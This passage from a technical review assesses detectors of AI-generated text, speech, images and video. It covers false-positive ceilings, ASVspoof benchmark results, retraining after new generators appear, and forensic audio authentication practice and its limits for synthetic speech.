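A threshold of 0.5 means something different on each detector's scale, so comparing detectors at the same number can mislead. Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" instead. The institution first decides the highest false positive rate it will accept. Each detector then gets whatever threshold keeps it under that ceiling, and the detectors compete on how few AI texts they miss. The table shows the misses, with ranges across the four models:

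| Ceiling on false positives | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 1–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

GPTZero missed 100% of AI text under a 0.5% ceiling on false positives, but less than 3% under a 1% ceiling. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have had scores near the maximum. No threshold could exclude those passages while still flagging most AI text, so GPTZero could meet the 0.5% ceiling only by flagging nothing. An institution that can accept a 1% false positive rate would find it about as useful as Pangram.

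Pangram was also the cheapest, at 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, against 4.2 cents for OriginalityAI and 5.7 for GPTZero.

Jabarian and Imas also tried a stricter ceiling of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, and Pangram missed 1% to 2% of AI texts. The corpus has only 1,992 human passages, too few to test this ceiling, because a single wrongly flagged passage exceeds it. Pangram wrongly flagged one, a rate of 0.05%. Even a detector that flags none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The human passages also came from public datasets, which detector companies could have used in training.

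Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last. They recommend regular published audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

### Edited text and unfamiliar writers

Later tests on purely human and purely AI text have mostly agreed. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts from before 2022 through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any of them. Both detected every text that the researchers generated with newer models. With no errors in 200 human texts, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

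*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had a better test of false positives because it used real essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Both also have a "mixed" label, and counting it as AI use raised the false positive rate. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and also lowering the required confidence raised the rate about tenfold. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of essays in an application. If a detector wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.5% of essays and each applicant sent six, about 3% of honest applicants would have at least one flagged essay.

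Detectors agree less about texts that weren't written for a test. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 published articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed about 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Some of the 118 may mix human and AI writing, but one detector must be wrong about each of the others, and the comparison can't show which.

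Detectors flag text much more often after AI has lightly edited it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had a model lightly edit abstracts of research papers. For abstracts from 2013–15, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and none of the originals, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. For abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 49%. The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of the recent originals, though some of those authors may have used AI.

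Many journals and universities permit such editing, so these flags are errors under their rules. The paper also reports that rewriting tools cut detection of fully AI-generated text to almost nothing, so that "honest editing currently faces more sanction risk than malicious evasion". This conflicts with Jabarian and Imas's test, in which Pangram performed well against a rewriting tool. The studies are a year apart, and rewriting tools may have improved between them.

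*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found the same problem in Arabic. OriginalityAI classified 96% of articles correctly, with a false positive rate of 8%. After GPT-4o polished human articles at the lightest setting, 10%, OriginalityAI recognised only 23% as human, compared with 90% after the same polishing by Claude Sonnet 4. The risk of being misclassified after using AI to fix grammar therefore depends heavily on which assistant a writer uses.

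People who write in a second language are probably more exposed to this, since they have more reason to ask for such help. In 2023, detectors also often flagged their unaided essays, and the low false positive rates in recent tests don't show that this problem has gone away. Jabarian and Imas didn't separate their writers by first language, and an average over novelists, journalists and reviewers could hide a high rate for a small group.

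### What gives AI text away

Text detectors could respond to word choice, to the order and shape of the argument, or to both. Madler measured the shape alone, using 176 questions such as what evidence a post offers and how it addresses its reader. A classifier given only the answers reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.0 out of 100 on posts from companies it had not seen in training. When each model reworded its own posts, the score was 96.1. An ordinary word-based classifier was almost perfect on the unedited posts, but rewording tends to defeat such classifiers. Madler works at the company Sitefire and tested only business blog posts that a model had written in one pass.

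All five models also tended to produce posts with the same common structures, while human posts were spread over rarer ones. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (September 2026) found that text from models without post-training was much harder to detect, which supports the hypothesis that today's detectors rely largely on traces of post-training.

### What a speech detector picks up

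Most voice generators work in stages. One network turns the words into a compressed description of the sound, such as a spectrogram (a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time) or a sequence of codes. A second network, called a vocoder or decoder, turns that description into a waveform. The description leaves out much of the fine detail, so the second network has to generate it, and the result has slightly regular patterns that differ from those in recorded human speech.

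Other traces come from the earlier stages. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) mentions rounding errors from generators that work with a limited set of codes, and an overly smooth spectrum from another type of generator. Timing can also differ, such as the length of pauses or of the silence at the start and end of a clip. But timing is a risky cue, because a detector can learn how one dataset's creators trimmed their clips. One of the leading teams in the main public competition removed silences from its training recordings.

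That competition is ASVspoof, which researchers have run since 2015. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report the results of the fifth edition, which drew 53 teams. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in studio-quality conditions, while this one used nearly 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks on their own equipment. The evaluation set had about 139,000 genuine clips and 542,000 fake ones, and the fakes came from 16 generators or attacks that were not in the training data.

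The usual measure in this field is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged equals the share of fake clips missed. Teams that could build on large pretrained speech models did best, and four of the top five had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of the evaluation set. At an EER of 3.3%, a detector is about 29 times as likely to flag a fake clip as a genuine one.

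At the organisers' invitation, the same four teams then ran their systems on recordings from older competitions and on a collection of clips of celebrities and politicians from social media:

| Test recordings | Equal error rate of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, with transmission effects | 13.1–25.6% |
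| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians | 6.9–14.7% |

At an equal error rate (EER) of 15%, a detector is less than six times as likely to flag AI-generated content as genuine content. No system was clearly better than the others across all six sets.

### Phone lines, codecs and re-recording

Part of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set went through MP3 and other compression, or through a simulated phone network. Detectors did worst on clips that had passed through Encodec, a neural codec, which compresses sound and rebuilds it with a neural network. They did next worst on clips that had passed through the narrow-band codecs typical of telephones. The organisers used an error score that counts wrongly rejecting a genuine clip as 1.9 times as bad as accepting a fake, on a scale where accepting everything scores 1. For the better half of the teams with pretrained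 models, the median score was 0.26 on Encodec clips and under 0.2 on other types. A score of 0.26 could mean, for example, wrongly flagging 5% of genuine clips and missing 16.5% of the fakes.

Neither this cost nor the EER gives the share of fakes that a system catches at a 1% false positive rate, the kind of figure Jabarian and Imas report for text. Speech researchers have had little reason to measure it, because much of their work protects voice logins at banks, where a wrongly rejected customer can try again. ASVspoof 5 also did not test detectors on clips played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, although disputed recordings are often re-recorded and doing so can only lower the theoretical ceiling on detection.

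Neural codecs also leave traces much like a vocoder's when they compress a real person's voice, and Wang and colleagues conclude that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake. Neural noise removal may leave similar traces. Genuine recordings are becoming more like AI output because phones and apps increasingly rebuild sound with neural networks, although discussions of convergence usually focus on AI output becoming more human. A detector trained on clean genuine speech could wrongly flag an ordinary call.

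Some of the competition's systems produced scores that were hard to use. The system with the lowest detection cost at the ideal threshold did no better than accepting everything or rejecting everything over a wide range of thresholds that a user might set in advance. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but the preset thresholds were meant for log-likelihood ratios. A simple conversion formula fixed most of the problem. Like OriginalityAI, the system ranked items well but gave misleading raw scores.

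### Newer voices

Detectors look worse in 2026 tests on current voice generators than in the competitions. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a public leaderboard, run by Podonos, on which nine of 11 downloadable detectors classified about 48% to 63% of clips correctly, when guessing would give 50%. One called every clip fake. Most such detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes came from systems of 2018 and earlier. Neural Defend sells a competing product, so it gains from this comparison, but *VoxENES 2026* (2026) also found a substantial drop in performance when it tested eight pretrained detectors, without further training, on recent voices in two languages.

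Commercial speech detectors may do much better, but much of the evidence comes from companies that sell them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* tested four kinds of detection on three new generators and found that no approach worked on all three except a near-perfect commercial model from UncovAI, which the paper promotes. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) identifies two basic difficulties, voices from previously unseen generators and inevitable false alarms on genuine speech.

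Human listeners are a weak fallback. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people were right 75% to 77% of the time on voices from traditional neural generators and newer flow-matching models, but only 61% to 66% of the time on voices from commercial services and generators built like language models.

### Images and video

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for images and video that Meta uses on its platforms. After training on one public collection of images, it correctly classified 98.6% of new images from that collection and 83.9% of images from a different one. For actual posts, Meta keeps collecting new examples and retraining the detector. Across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, 88.6% of the posts it flagged were AI-generated, and it caught 85.3% of the AI-generated posts. If 15%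 of the test posts were AI-generated, as in the training data, it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of genuine posts. These figures are approximate because Meta mostly labelled a post as AI when its text or comments mentioned AI, so an undisclosed AI image counted as genuine.

Older test sets for video detectors contain real footage in which someone swapped or altered a face, so a detector could look for mismatches between the face and the rest of the picture. The videos in *DF26* (2026) were made entirely by seven recent generators and have no such mismatch. *DF26* reports that detectors with strong results on the older sets often fail on generators they have not seen.

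### Why accuracy drops on new generators

A classifier learns whatever differences best separate real from fake items in its training set, whether or not fakes from later generators will show them. If all the fake speech in that set comes from a few vocoders, the traces those vocoders leave are the easiest thing to learn. Speech from a new generator that doesn't leave those traces can then pass as genuine, even if it has other obvious flaws.

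A generator can therefore be hard to detect because it is unfamiliar, even if it is not good. The ASVspoof systems did worse on fakes from 2015 and 2019 than on newer ones that resembled their training data. Among teams that could train only on the competition's own data, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest came from two modern voice-cloning systems.

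Some of the rise in errors in the table above is probably due to differences in the genuine recordings. The older ASVspoof sets used different real speakers, recorded in a studio, and a detector trained on volunteers using home equipment may misjudge them.

### What retraining restores

Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, measured both the decline and the recovery. They used 54 English voice generators from the previous eight years, grouped in the order in which a public dataset had added them. Their largest detector had already learned from ASVspoof data. Its EER was 0.40% on the oldest group, 5.40% on the next-to-newest and 6.42% on the newest. They then gave it between half an hour and eight hours of synthetic speech from one group, together with the same amount of genuine speech. Its EER on the newest group changed as follows:

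| Extra synthetic speech | From the newest group | From the next-to-newest | From the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.42% | 6.42% | 6.42% |
| 0.5 hours | 6.35% | 6.37% | 6.38% |
| 2 hours | 5.36% | 5.64% | 6.39% |
| 4 hours | 2.23% | 3.22% | 5.92% |
| 8 hours | 0.57% | 1.52% | 3.99% |

Training the detector on half an hour of new speech barely reduced its error, while eight hours removed over 90% of it. Speech from the next-to-newest group helped nearly as much, perhaps because the generators share techniques. Eight hours of training on the newest voices also improved the detector's performance on the oldest ones.

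The experiment tested retraining under easier conditions than real use. The test clips were new but came from the same generators as the extra training clips. The genuine speech in training and testing also came from one collection, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognize that collection. This could be why even retraining with speech from the oldest group cut the error on the newest by more than a third.

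Broader training data helps with unfamiliar material too, though less. Wang, Delgado and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 sets. Its EER over all the sets together was 26% with only the 2015 data, 15% with only the ASVspoof 5 data, and 13% with both. On the clips of celebrities and politicians, the EER fell from 12% to 2%. On a set of fakes made with neural codecs, however, no combination brought the EER below 21%.

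### How long the lag lasts

For text, the lag between a new model and its detection can be short. The two Claude models in the test by Jabarian and Imas are dated 14 May 2025, and the first version of their paper is dated 26 August. Within those 15 weeks, Pangram and GPTZero were catching at least 97% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Either the companies had already retrained their detectors or the detectors worked on the new model without retraining. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't disclose their training data.

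A detector's developer could probably collect eight hours of speech from a public voice service in a day or two. Noticing that a new generator is in circulation may take longer. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi suggest tracking how far incoming fakes drift from a reference set, and they found that fakes from newer generators tended to drift further. However, they measured this on clips they already knew were fake, and a company monitoring real traffic would first have to find the fakes. If someone builds a private voice generator and uses it rarely, detector developers may never get samples to train on.

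Downloadable detectors lag furthest behind new generators because their creators often train them once and publish them. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that RoBERTa, a detector trained on output from a 2019 model, wrongly flagged at least 90% of human passages at every fixed threshold they tried. In 2026, the downloadable speech detectors on the Podonos leaderboard performed close to chance after being trained on voice data that was at least eight years old.

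### Steady decline or a repeating cycle?

If detection were in steady decline, detectors would do a little worse on each new generation of fakes even after retraining. In a repeating cycle, accuracy would drop with each new generator and then return to about where it was. Scores from successive competitions can't show which is happening, because the organisers change the test each time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes test sets growing from simple statistical voices in 2015 to large collections that now include deliberate attacks on detectors.

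In the retraining experiment, after eight hours of training on speech from the same group, the EER was 0.05% for the oldest group, 1.19% for the next-to-newest and 0.57% for the newest. Both newer groups were still harder to detect than the oldest, but the newest was easier than the one before it. That looks more like a cycle than a steady decline in detection, although three points with different numbers of generators in each group are weak evidence for any trend.

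The evidence for a cycle is stronger for text, as long as the task is to recognise what an assistant wrote on request. Commercial detectors were almost perfect on text from the models of early 2025, and Madler's word-based classifier was almost perfect on text from the far more capable models of 2026. Detectors are weaker on very short posts, text that a person and a model wrote together, and text from models without post-training. Retraining helps least with lightly edited text, because a human article with a few AI corrections is close to the original.

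Results for speech are less settled. Detectors recover well on a generator once they have trained on its output, but no system in the ASVspoof tests was accurate on every collection of recordings. Wang, Delgado and colleagues worry that most leading teams now use nearly the same kinds of network, and suggest that breakthroughs may come from new network designs, better training data or other ways of training. Genuine recordings also contain more and more neural processing, and retraining on newer fakes doesn't address this unless developers keep collecting new genuine speech too.

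## How forensic examiners authenticate an audio recording

A forensic examiner starts from a claim about a file, for example that a particular phone recorded a particular conversation one evening without a break, whereas a detector judges what kind of sound the file contains. The examiner's task is to find out whether the recording is consistent with the way someone says it came about, according to *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, last revised in 2018. The guide comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic specialists who write guidance by consensus.

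An AI detector and a forensic examiner can reach different conclusions about the same file. If someone cuts the word "not" out of a genuine recording, a detector is right to pass it because no AI made any of the sound, but the recording isn't what its owner says it is. A detector may also flag a real phone call that took place exactly as claimed. Authentication doesn't establish who is speaking, either. If an impressionist imitates someone over the phone, the recording is authentic, and only a voice comparison would reveal the impersonation.

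Most recordings never need forensic analysis, because someone who was present testifies that the recording matches their memory. Analysis is needed when nobody can do that or when the other side disputes it. The examiner asks when and where the recording was made, who was there, who has held the file since, and which device made it, down to the serial number and power source. The examiner treats each answer as a hypothesis to test. SWGDE also wants examiners to guard against biasing information from whoever submits the file.

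### A disputed pause

SWGDE works through a sample case in which a laboratory receives a compact disc containing a conversation between two people. One says the recording is continuous, but the other says someone paused the recorder, so the court should exclude the recording. The file is 4.5 seconds long and seems to come from an Olympus WS-321M, a small digital voice recorder.

Examiners first scan the disc, make exact copies and compute a hash, a short code derived from every bit of the data. If anyone later changes a single bit, the hash will almost certainly change too. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Forensic Audio* treats a bit-for-bit copy as equivalent to the original, but advises laboratories to ask for the recorder as well, because it has a clock, settings and time stamps and can make test recordings.

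A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but the file could have been fake from the start. SWGDE notes in *Best Practices for Image Authentication* that a matching hash can't show that the scene in a picture is true. When a messaging app re-encodes a recording, the new file has a different hash, so the examiner can't use the hash to tie the copy to the file on the phone.

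### File structure and test recordings

Next, the examiners read the file's raw bytes, which contain the recorder's make and model, the audio format and a log of the session. According to the log, recording started at 11:26:07 and stopped at 11:26:43, but the recorder captured only four seconds and was paused for the other 32. This gives the examiners good evidence of a pause before they analyse any sound.

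Examiners still have to check that they have read the log correctly and that a pause, rather than an edit, caused the break. They use the laboratory's own WS-321M recorder to make a continuous recording, one with a ten-second pause, and one that they stop. They also open a copy of the disputed file in the editing program Adobe Audition, remove a portion and save the result. Then they run the same analyses on these files as on the disputed one.

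The paused test file has the same structure as the disputed one, and its log correctly shows a ten-second pause. The edited copy has lost the Olympus data, contains the name of the editing program, and has its audio in a newer version of the Windows Media format. SWGDE notes that the difference is this clear only for Olympus files of this type. The comparison links the disputed file only to the recorder model, because the laboratory used a different unit.

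These steps are meant to catch anyone who opens a recording in an editor and saves it again. A file straight from a voice generator would normally lack the recorder's structure and log, so it would fail too. But someone could add false data, and SWGDE warns that someone might alter a recording elsewhere and put it back on the device.

A messaging app that re-encodes a recording usually replaces the original file structure with its own. SWGDE says that analysing the original format is then impossible, though the sound may still be useful. Examiners can send test recordings through the same app for comparison, but apps change their processing, and the examiner may not know which version handled the disputed copy.

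A voice message is different because the first stored version may be the app's own compressed file. In that case, an examiner should expect an original to have the app's file structure.

### Listening and looking for joins

Examiners listen to the unprocessed recording repeatedly, focusing on the voices in one pass and on background noise or unexpected sounds in another. They also study the waveform, which plots signal strength over time, and the spectrogram. In the sample case, the waveform, the spectrogram and a plot of the signal's power all show a break at about 2.7 seconds that matches the break in the paused test file.

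These methods are suited to finding cuts and insertions. Joining two pieces of sound end to end may make the waveform jump abruptly from one sample to the next. Software finds such jumps by calculating how much the signal changes between neighbouring samples, but SWGDE says only that this can detect "some crude edits".

A generator that produces a whole clip in one go leaves no joins, so a search for them finds nothing, just as it would in a genuine, uninterrupted recording. This is the main weakness of the traditional methods against synthetic speech. Many of them look for a part that doesn't match the rest, and a wholly synthetic recording is consistent throughout. The examiner may still notice missing breaths or odd pauses, but is then judging whether a machine made the sound, much as a detector does.

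Re-encoding can smear or hide the small click at a join. Internet voice calls can also lose short stretches of sound, which leaves gaps that resemble cuts.

### Compression, background and electronics

Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, which leaves numerical patterns in the sound. If software compresses a file a second time, traces of the first compression may remain. Examiners look for these traces to check claims that a file is an original recording and to find edits.

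Signs of double compression are weak evidence of whether speech is synthetic. A generated clip compressed only once may look like an original. A generated clip converted to another format may show two rounds of compression, but so may a genuine recording that a friend forwarded. Once a messaging app has re-encoded the file, an examiner expects a second round in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

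Background sound can also reveal an edit. A refrigerator hum that stops in the middle of a word, or an echo that changes between two sentences, suggests that someone inserted material from elsewhere. A wholly synthetic clip might have no room sound, or it might have a plausible background that stays the same throughout. A consistency check would find nothing wrong with the second kind, but examiners may also ask to visit the room, and comparing it with the recording might reveal a mismatch.

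A recorder's microphone and circuits can add a small constant voltage, called DC offset, which shifts the waveform away from its centre line. Examiners compare this offset, the number of levels used to store the signal, and the average strength of each frequency with those in test recordings made on the device that supposedly produced the file. Audio spliced in from another device may differ in any of these. So may a synthetic clip, since its maker wanted it to sound like a person and had no particular reason to imitate the recorder.

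SWGDE is cautious about relying on DC offset, which changes with the settings, the microphone and the location. The average offset of a whole recording is usually not enough to support a conclusion. An app may also remove the offset when it processes the sound, and its noise suppression may remove the sound of the room.

### Mains hum

Electric network frequency (ENF) analysis uses the faint hum that some recorders pick up from the mains supply. The supply alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact rate drifts slightly, and at any moment it is nearly the same across a whole grid. An examiner who extracts the drift from a recording can match it with stored grid records to date the recording. An abrupt break in the hum may also indicate a cut.

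The sample file contains no hum, and at 4.5 seconds it would be far too short for a match anyway. Many recordings also lack hum, particularly those made on battery-powered devices away from mains wiring.

Molly Schutten and Amelia Gully tested what happens to the hum when a generator converts one person's speech into another person's voice (conference abstracts of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics, IAFPA, 2025). They used an ElevenLabs voice-cloning service to convert recordings of a man and a woman into the voice of a second woman. When the original recordings had hum and the sample of the target voice did not, the hum disappeared.

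When the sample of the target voice contained hum, the output contained a hum-like sound. This sound covered a wider band of frequencies than real hum, often dropped in and out abruptly, and wasn't suitable for the usual analysis. Sometimes it appeared around 50 Hz even though the sample had hum only at 100 Hz. Schutten and Gully suggest the system had learned that the two frequencies occur together.

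This makes the hum one of the more promising traditional tools against synthetic speech, because the system generated an imitation of the hum instead of preserving the original's timing information. But the study was exploratory, covering three speakers and one service as it was in August 2024. A genuine match also shows only when a recording was made. A recorder placed next to a loudspeaker picks up real hum even if the loudspeaker is playing synthetic speech. Messaging apps and phone lines often weaken low frequencies, so the hum may be lost, although higher multiples of its frequency sometimes survive.

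### How examiners word their conclusions

SWGDE allows three results: consistent with an original, inconclusive, or inconsistent with an original. In the sample case, the laboratory reports that the file is consistent with an original recording from an Olympus WS-321M and that it contains a pause. So the recording is apparently an original, but the party who called it continuous was wrong.

"Consistent with an original" means that the examiner found nothing to contradict the claim that the recording is original. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how often a false claim would pass the same tests. A clumsy splice would rarely pass the search for joins, but a clip that a generator produced in one go would pass about as often as a genuine recording. Finding the waveform consistent with an original therefore provides almost no evidence, on its own, about whether the speech is synthetic.

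SWGDE also tells examiners to avoid language that implies complete certainty, except about known alterations or deletions. Examiners elsewhere don't always avoid it. In another of the IAFPA abstracts, Honglin Cao and Danyang Li examine 497 Chinese court judgments from 2016 to 2020 that involved audio authentication. In 65% of the opinions on whether a recording had been edited, examiners found "no evidence of editing", but in 26% they said outright that the recording was unedited. The experts appeared in court in only 12 of the 497 cases.

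Cao and Li found only three cases in which a second examiner repeated the work, and in all three the conclusions conflicted. In one, a private institution had confirmed that a recording was edited, and a public one changed the conclusion to "inconclusive". These cases reached a second examiner because a party was unhappy with the first, so they can't show how often examiners disagree in general. Even so, the conflicts are a reason for a laboratory to need evidence that its conclusions are reproducible.

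"Inconclusive" is often the right answer for a short, noisy or re-encoded copy when nobody can produce the original recording device. But an examiner who calls every difficult recording inconclusive will have a low error rate, so a study of examiners' accuracy has to report how often they gave that answer and on which recordings.

### Likelihood ratios for synthetic speech

Some forensic specialists want to replace these categories with a likelihood ratio, at least when judging whether speech is synthetic. In the IAFPA collection, Finnian Kelly of the company Oxford Wave Research and colleagues from the London and Canadian police describe two ways to calculate this ratio from a detector's score.

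In the common-source approach, the examiner estimates how often synthetic speech in general produces such a score and how often genuine speech does. In the specific-source approach, the examiner estimates the same for one person's voice, which requires collecting many genuine recordings of that person and making many clones of the voice. The specific-source approach more closely fits the question in a case like Jeremy Moss's, but Kelly and colleagues expect the common-source approach to be more practical.

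*Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) tries the speaker-specific approach with measurements of individual speech sounds, such as vowels. According to a summary by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the researchers fit two statistical models for each speaker, one to the real sounds and one to the cloned ones. The log-likelihood ratio for a disputed sound compares how well each model predicts it. Some features that examiners already use to compare voices worked well, but some measurements of the recording as a whole added little, so an examiner who is good at telling speakers apart can't simply apply the same methods to clones.

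Any such ratio is only as reliable as the recordings used to calculate it. Kelly and colleagues list factors to understand before choosing those recordings: the recording device, noise, compression, length, the generator, and the speaker's sex, age, language and accent. In a disputed case the generator is usually unknown, and an examiner who uses clones from the wrong generators can get a precise ratio that is badly wrong.

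Small tests also limit how large a likelihood ratio an examiner can defend. Oxford Wave Research reports in the IAFPA abstracts that its detector, FAUXDIO, had an equal error rate of 0.12% on 1,000 clips from ASVspoof 5. If that rate is accurate, a flag is about 830 times as probable for a fake clip as for a genuine one. But only 220 of the clips were genuine, and a single false flag among them would have been a false-flag rate of 0.45%. There were apparently none, but with so few genuine clips the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence.

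The test therefore supports a ratio of only about 70, and only for recordings like those in ASVspoof 5. To justify a ratio of 1,000 in this way, a laboratory would need to test about 3,000 genuine recordings similar to the disputed one without falsely flagging any.

Phonexia, a voice technology company, already sells forensic software that reports a logarithmic likelihood ratio for synthetic against genuine speech, with positive scores pointing towards synthetic. The Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology's *AES 8th International Conference on Audio Forensics* (2024) describes a method, presented by Luca Cuccovillo and colleagues at the institute, for converting a detector's raw scores into such ratios. The method addresses the problem of misleading scores in the ASVspoof competition, but it can't make up for test recordings that differ from the one in dispute.

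### Can trained analysts identify synthetic speech?

In a Puerto Rican case in February 2025, a court sent investigators a 76-second recording of a phone call in which someone repeats the name "Keishla". Fernández and Flores Báez report in *When Voices Lie* that they asked the alleged speaker to say the name three times into a studio microphone, then compared those recordings with two fragments of the call.

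The pitch was between 227 and 253 Hz in the reference recordings and between 336 and 384 Hz in the disputed fragments. Two vowels in the fragments also had much lower resonances, the frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens. The second resonance of the vowel "i" was 1,220 Hz, compared with 2,100 to 2,460 Hz for the two vowels in the reference recordings. The analysts heard no breathing around the name, and they found clicks, bursts of static and call-waiting tones that they attributed to another device.

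The article concludes that the recording was a composite that probably included synthetic speech, and it calls the finding that the voice wasn't natural, continuous speech "undeniable". SWGDE, whose practices the article cites as its standard, advises against that kind of certainty.

The differences in the voice are weak evidence of cloning. A clone is meant to match the speaker, so a mismatch in pitch and resonance points more naturally to another person, altered audio, or the same person speaking differently. The analysts compared the fragments with speech recorded in a studio, but people raise their pitch when they call out a name. High pitch also makes resonances harder to measure, and phone processing can remove quiet breaths. The clicks and call-waiting tones are better evidence of editing, though a real call can contain both. The analysts may be right about the recording, but they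 don't report how often genuine phone calls have these features, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

Ronin4n6 Labs' *When Claims Outpace Science*, published on 22 January 2026, is a practitioner's critique of the article. It accepts that features such as smooth spectra and missing breaths can be useful leads, but objects to treating them as a forensic method. A forensic method needs known error rates, results that the same examiner can repeat and others can reproduce, published procedures, peer review and clear limits, and must suit the question in the case. According to the critique, no published validation study covers the detection of AI-generated audio, and no SWGDE document addresses synthetic audio.

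Ronin4n6 Labs proposes that examiners tell a court "We cannot directly detect AI‑generated audio" and report only inconsistencies with natural speech recorded on a real device in a real place. The quoted statement is too strong as a claim about the technology, since trained detectors do separate many synthetic clips from genuine ones. But it reasonably describes what an examiner can currently defend about a single disputed recording.

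### Has anything changed since?

Neither gap had closed by July 2026. SWGDE's *Current Documents*, whose newest entry dates from 21 July, lists no title that refers to synthetic audio, and the authentication guide is still the 2018 version. *Drafts Released For Comment* has no such title either, and *Core Competencies for Forensic Audio*, updated in March 2025, does not include synthetic speech among its skills.

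SWGDE has gone further with pictures. Its image guide covers AI-generated content and suggests examining features such as skin, hair and the number of fingers. It recommends authenticating a series of images or a video, because people may be unable to tell that a single picture of a person is generated. Any future audio guide would face the same problem as the advice on fingers, since generators can stop making the mistakes that examiners are told to look for.

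In August 2025, SWGDE's *Best Practices for Enhancement of Digital Audio* also added neural networks to its list of ways to reduce wind noise, rustling and background sound. A laboratory that uses one has to keep the unprocessed recording for any test for synthetic speech, because the network may leave traces in the cleaned copy.

Examiners also still lack validated methods for detecting AI-generated audio. Ronin4n6 Labs' *New White Paper* (March 2026) assesses several kinds of AI-audio detection against principles from the US standards agency NIST and concludes that they don't yet meet the requirements for forensic use. The same critic wrote both pieces, but people who develop such methods agree. *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection* (Bartle, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) says there is "no established and validated framework" for forensic speech experts to answer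 questions about deepfakes.

Bartle and colleagues, at London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York, make the better case for trained analysts. The police have made a large set of genuine recordings and of clones from several commercial systems. Phoneticians first listen to a cross-section for differences in vowels, consonants, pitch, voice quality, hesitations and breathing, then measure how well each feature distinguishes the two on a larger set. Other researchers look for mathematical traces in the signal. The team will test the chosen features on recordings it hasn't used before, then combine them with automatic detectors.

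An analyst can explain a finding to a jury by pointing to a particular vowel, whereas a neural network's score is hard to explain. Analysts may also notice kinds of mistakes that a detector hasn't learned. But FAUXDIO's developers warn that voice conversion with a suitable donor can hide some of the phonetic cues analysts used to rely on, because a real person supplies the rhythm and pronunciation. Tests on text-to-speech clones wouldn't show how analysts perform on voice conversion.

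Laboratories would also have to revalidate methods for detecting synthetic speech more often than most forensic methods. A study of how one recorder model stores its files stays useful as long as people use that model, but a study of voice clones becomes less useful when a new generator appears. A laboratory would therefore have to keep testing its method and state in each report which generators the tests had covered.

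### Evidence outside the sound

Total variation distance limits any method that uses the sound alone, but several steps in an authentication draw on something else.

| Step | Evidence besides the sound itself | What a perfect copy of the voice would leave to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Listening, waveform, spectrogram, search for joins | None | Nothing |
| Compression history, DC offset, bit depth, average spectrum | Test recordings from the claimed model | The recorder's characteristics |
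| Room and background | The claimed location | The acoustics of that place |
| Mains hum | Grid records for the claimed time | Hum that fits that time |
| File structure and metadata | Data stored with the sound | The recorder's structure and log |
| Hash and custody records | Earlier copies, and people who held the file | A false history |
| Examination of the device | Clock, file numbering, deleted and neighbouring files | The contents of the device |

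When examiners check compression, electronics, room acoustics and hum, they still analyse the sound, but they compare it with a much narrower class than human speech in general. Even if nobody could tell a voice clone from human speech, it might still be easy to tell from speech captured by a particular recorder in a particular room on a particular day. Someone who knew all those details could try to imitate them, so these checks make forgery harder but don't remove the limit on detection.

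Checks of the file's history and the recording device can work even if the sound itself contains no evidence. Suppose an examiner finds the recording in a recorder's memory, with a matching session log and the expected neighbouring files, and that this happens for 90% of genuine recordings and 2% of fakes (both figures are invented). The finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.90, or about 0.02, so it divides the odds that the recording is fake by 45. The total variation distance between genuine and fake recordings is at least 0.88 for this evidence, compared with zero for the sound.

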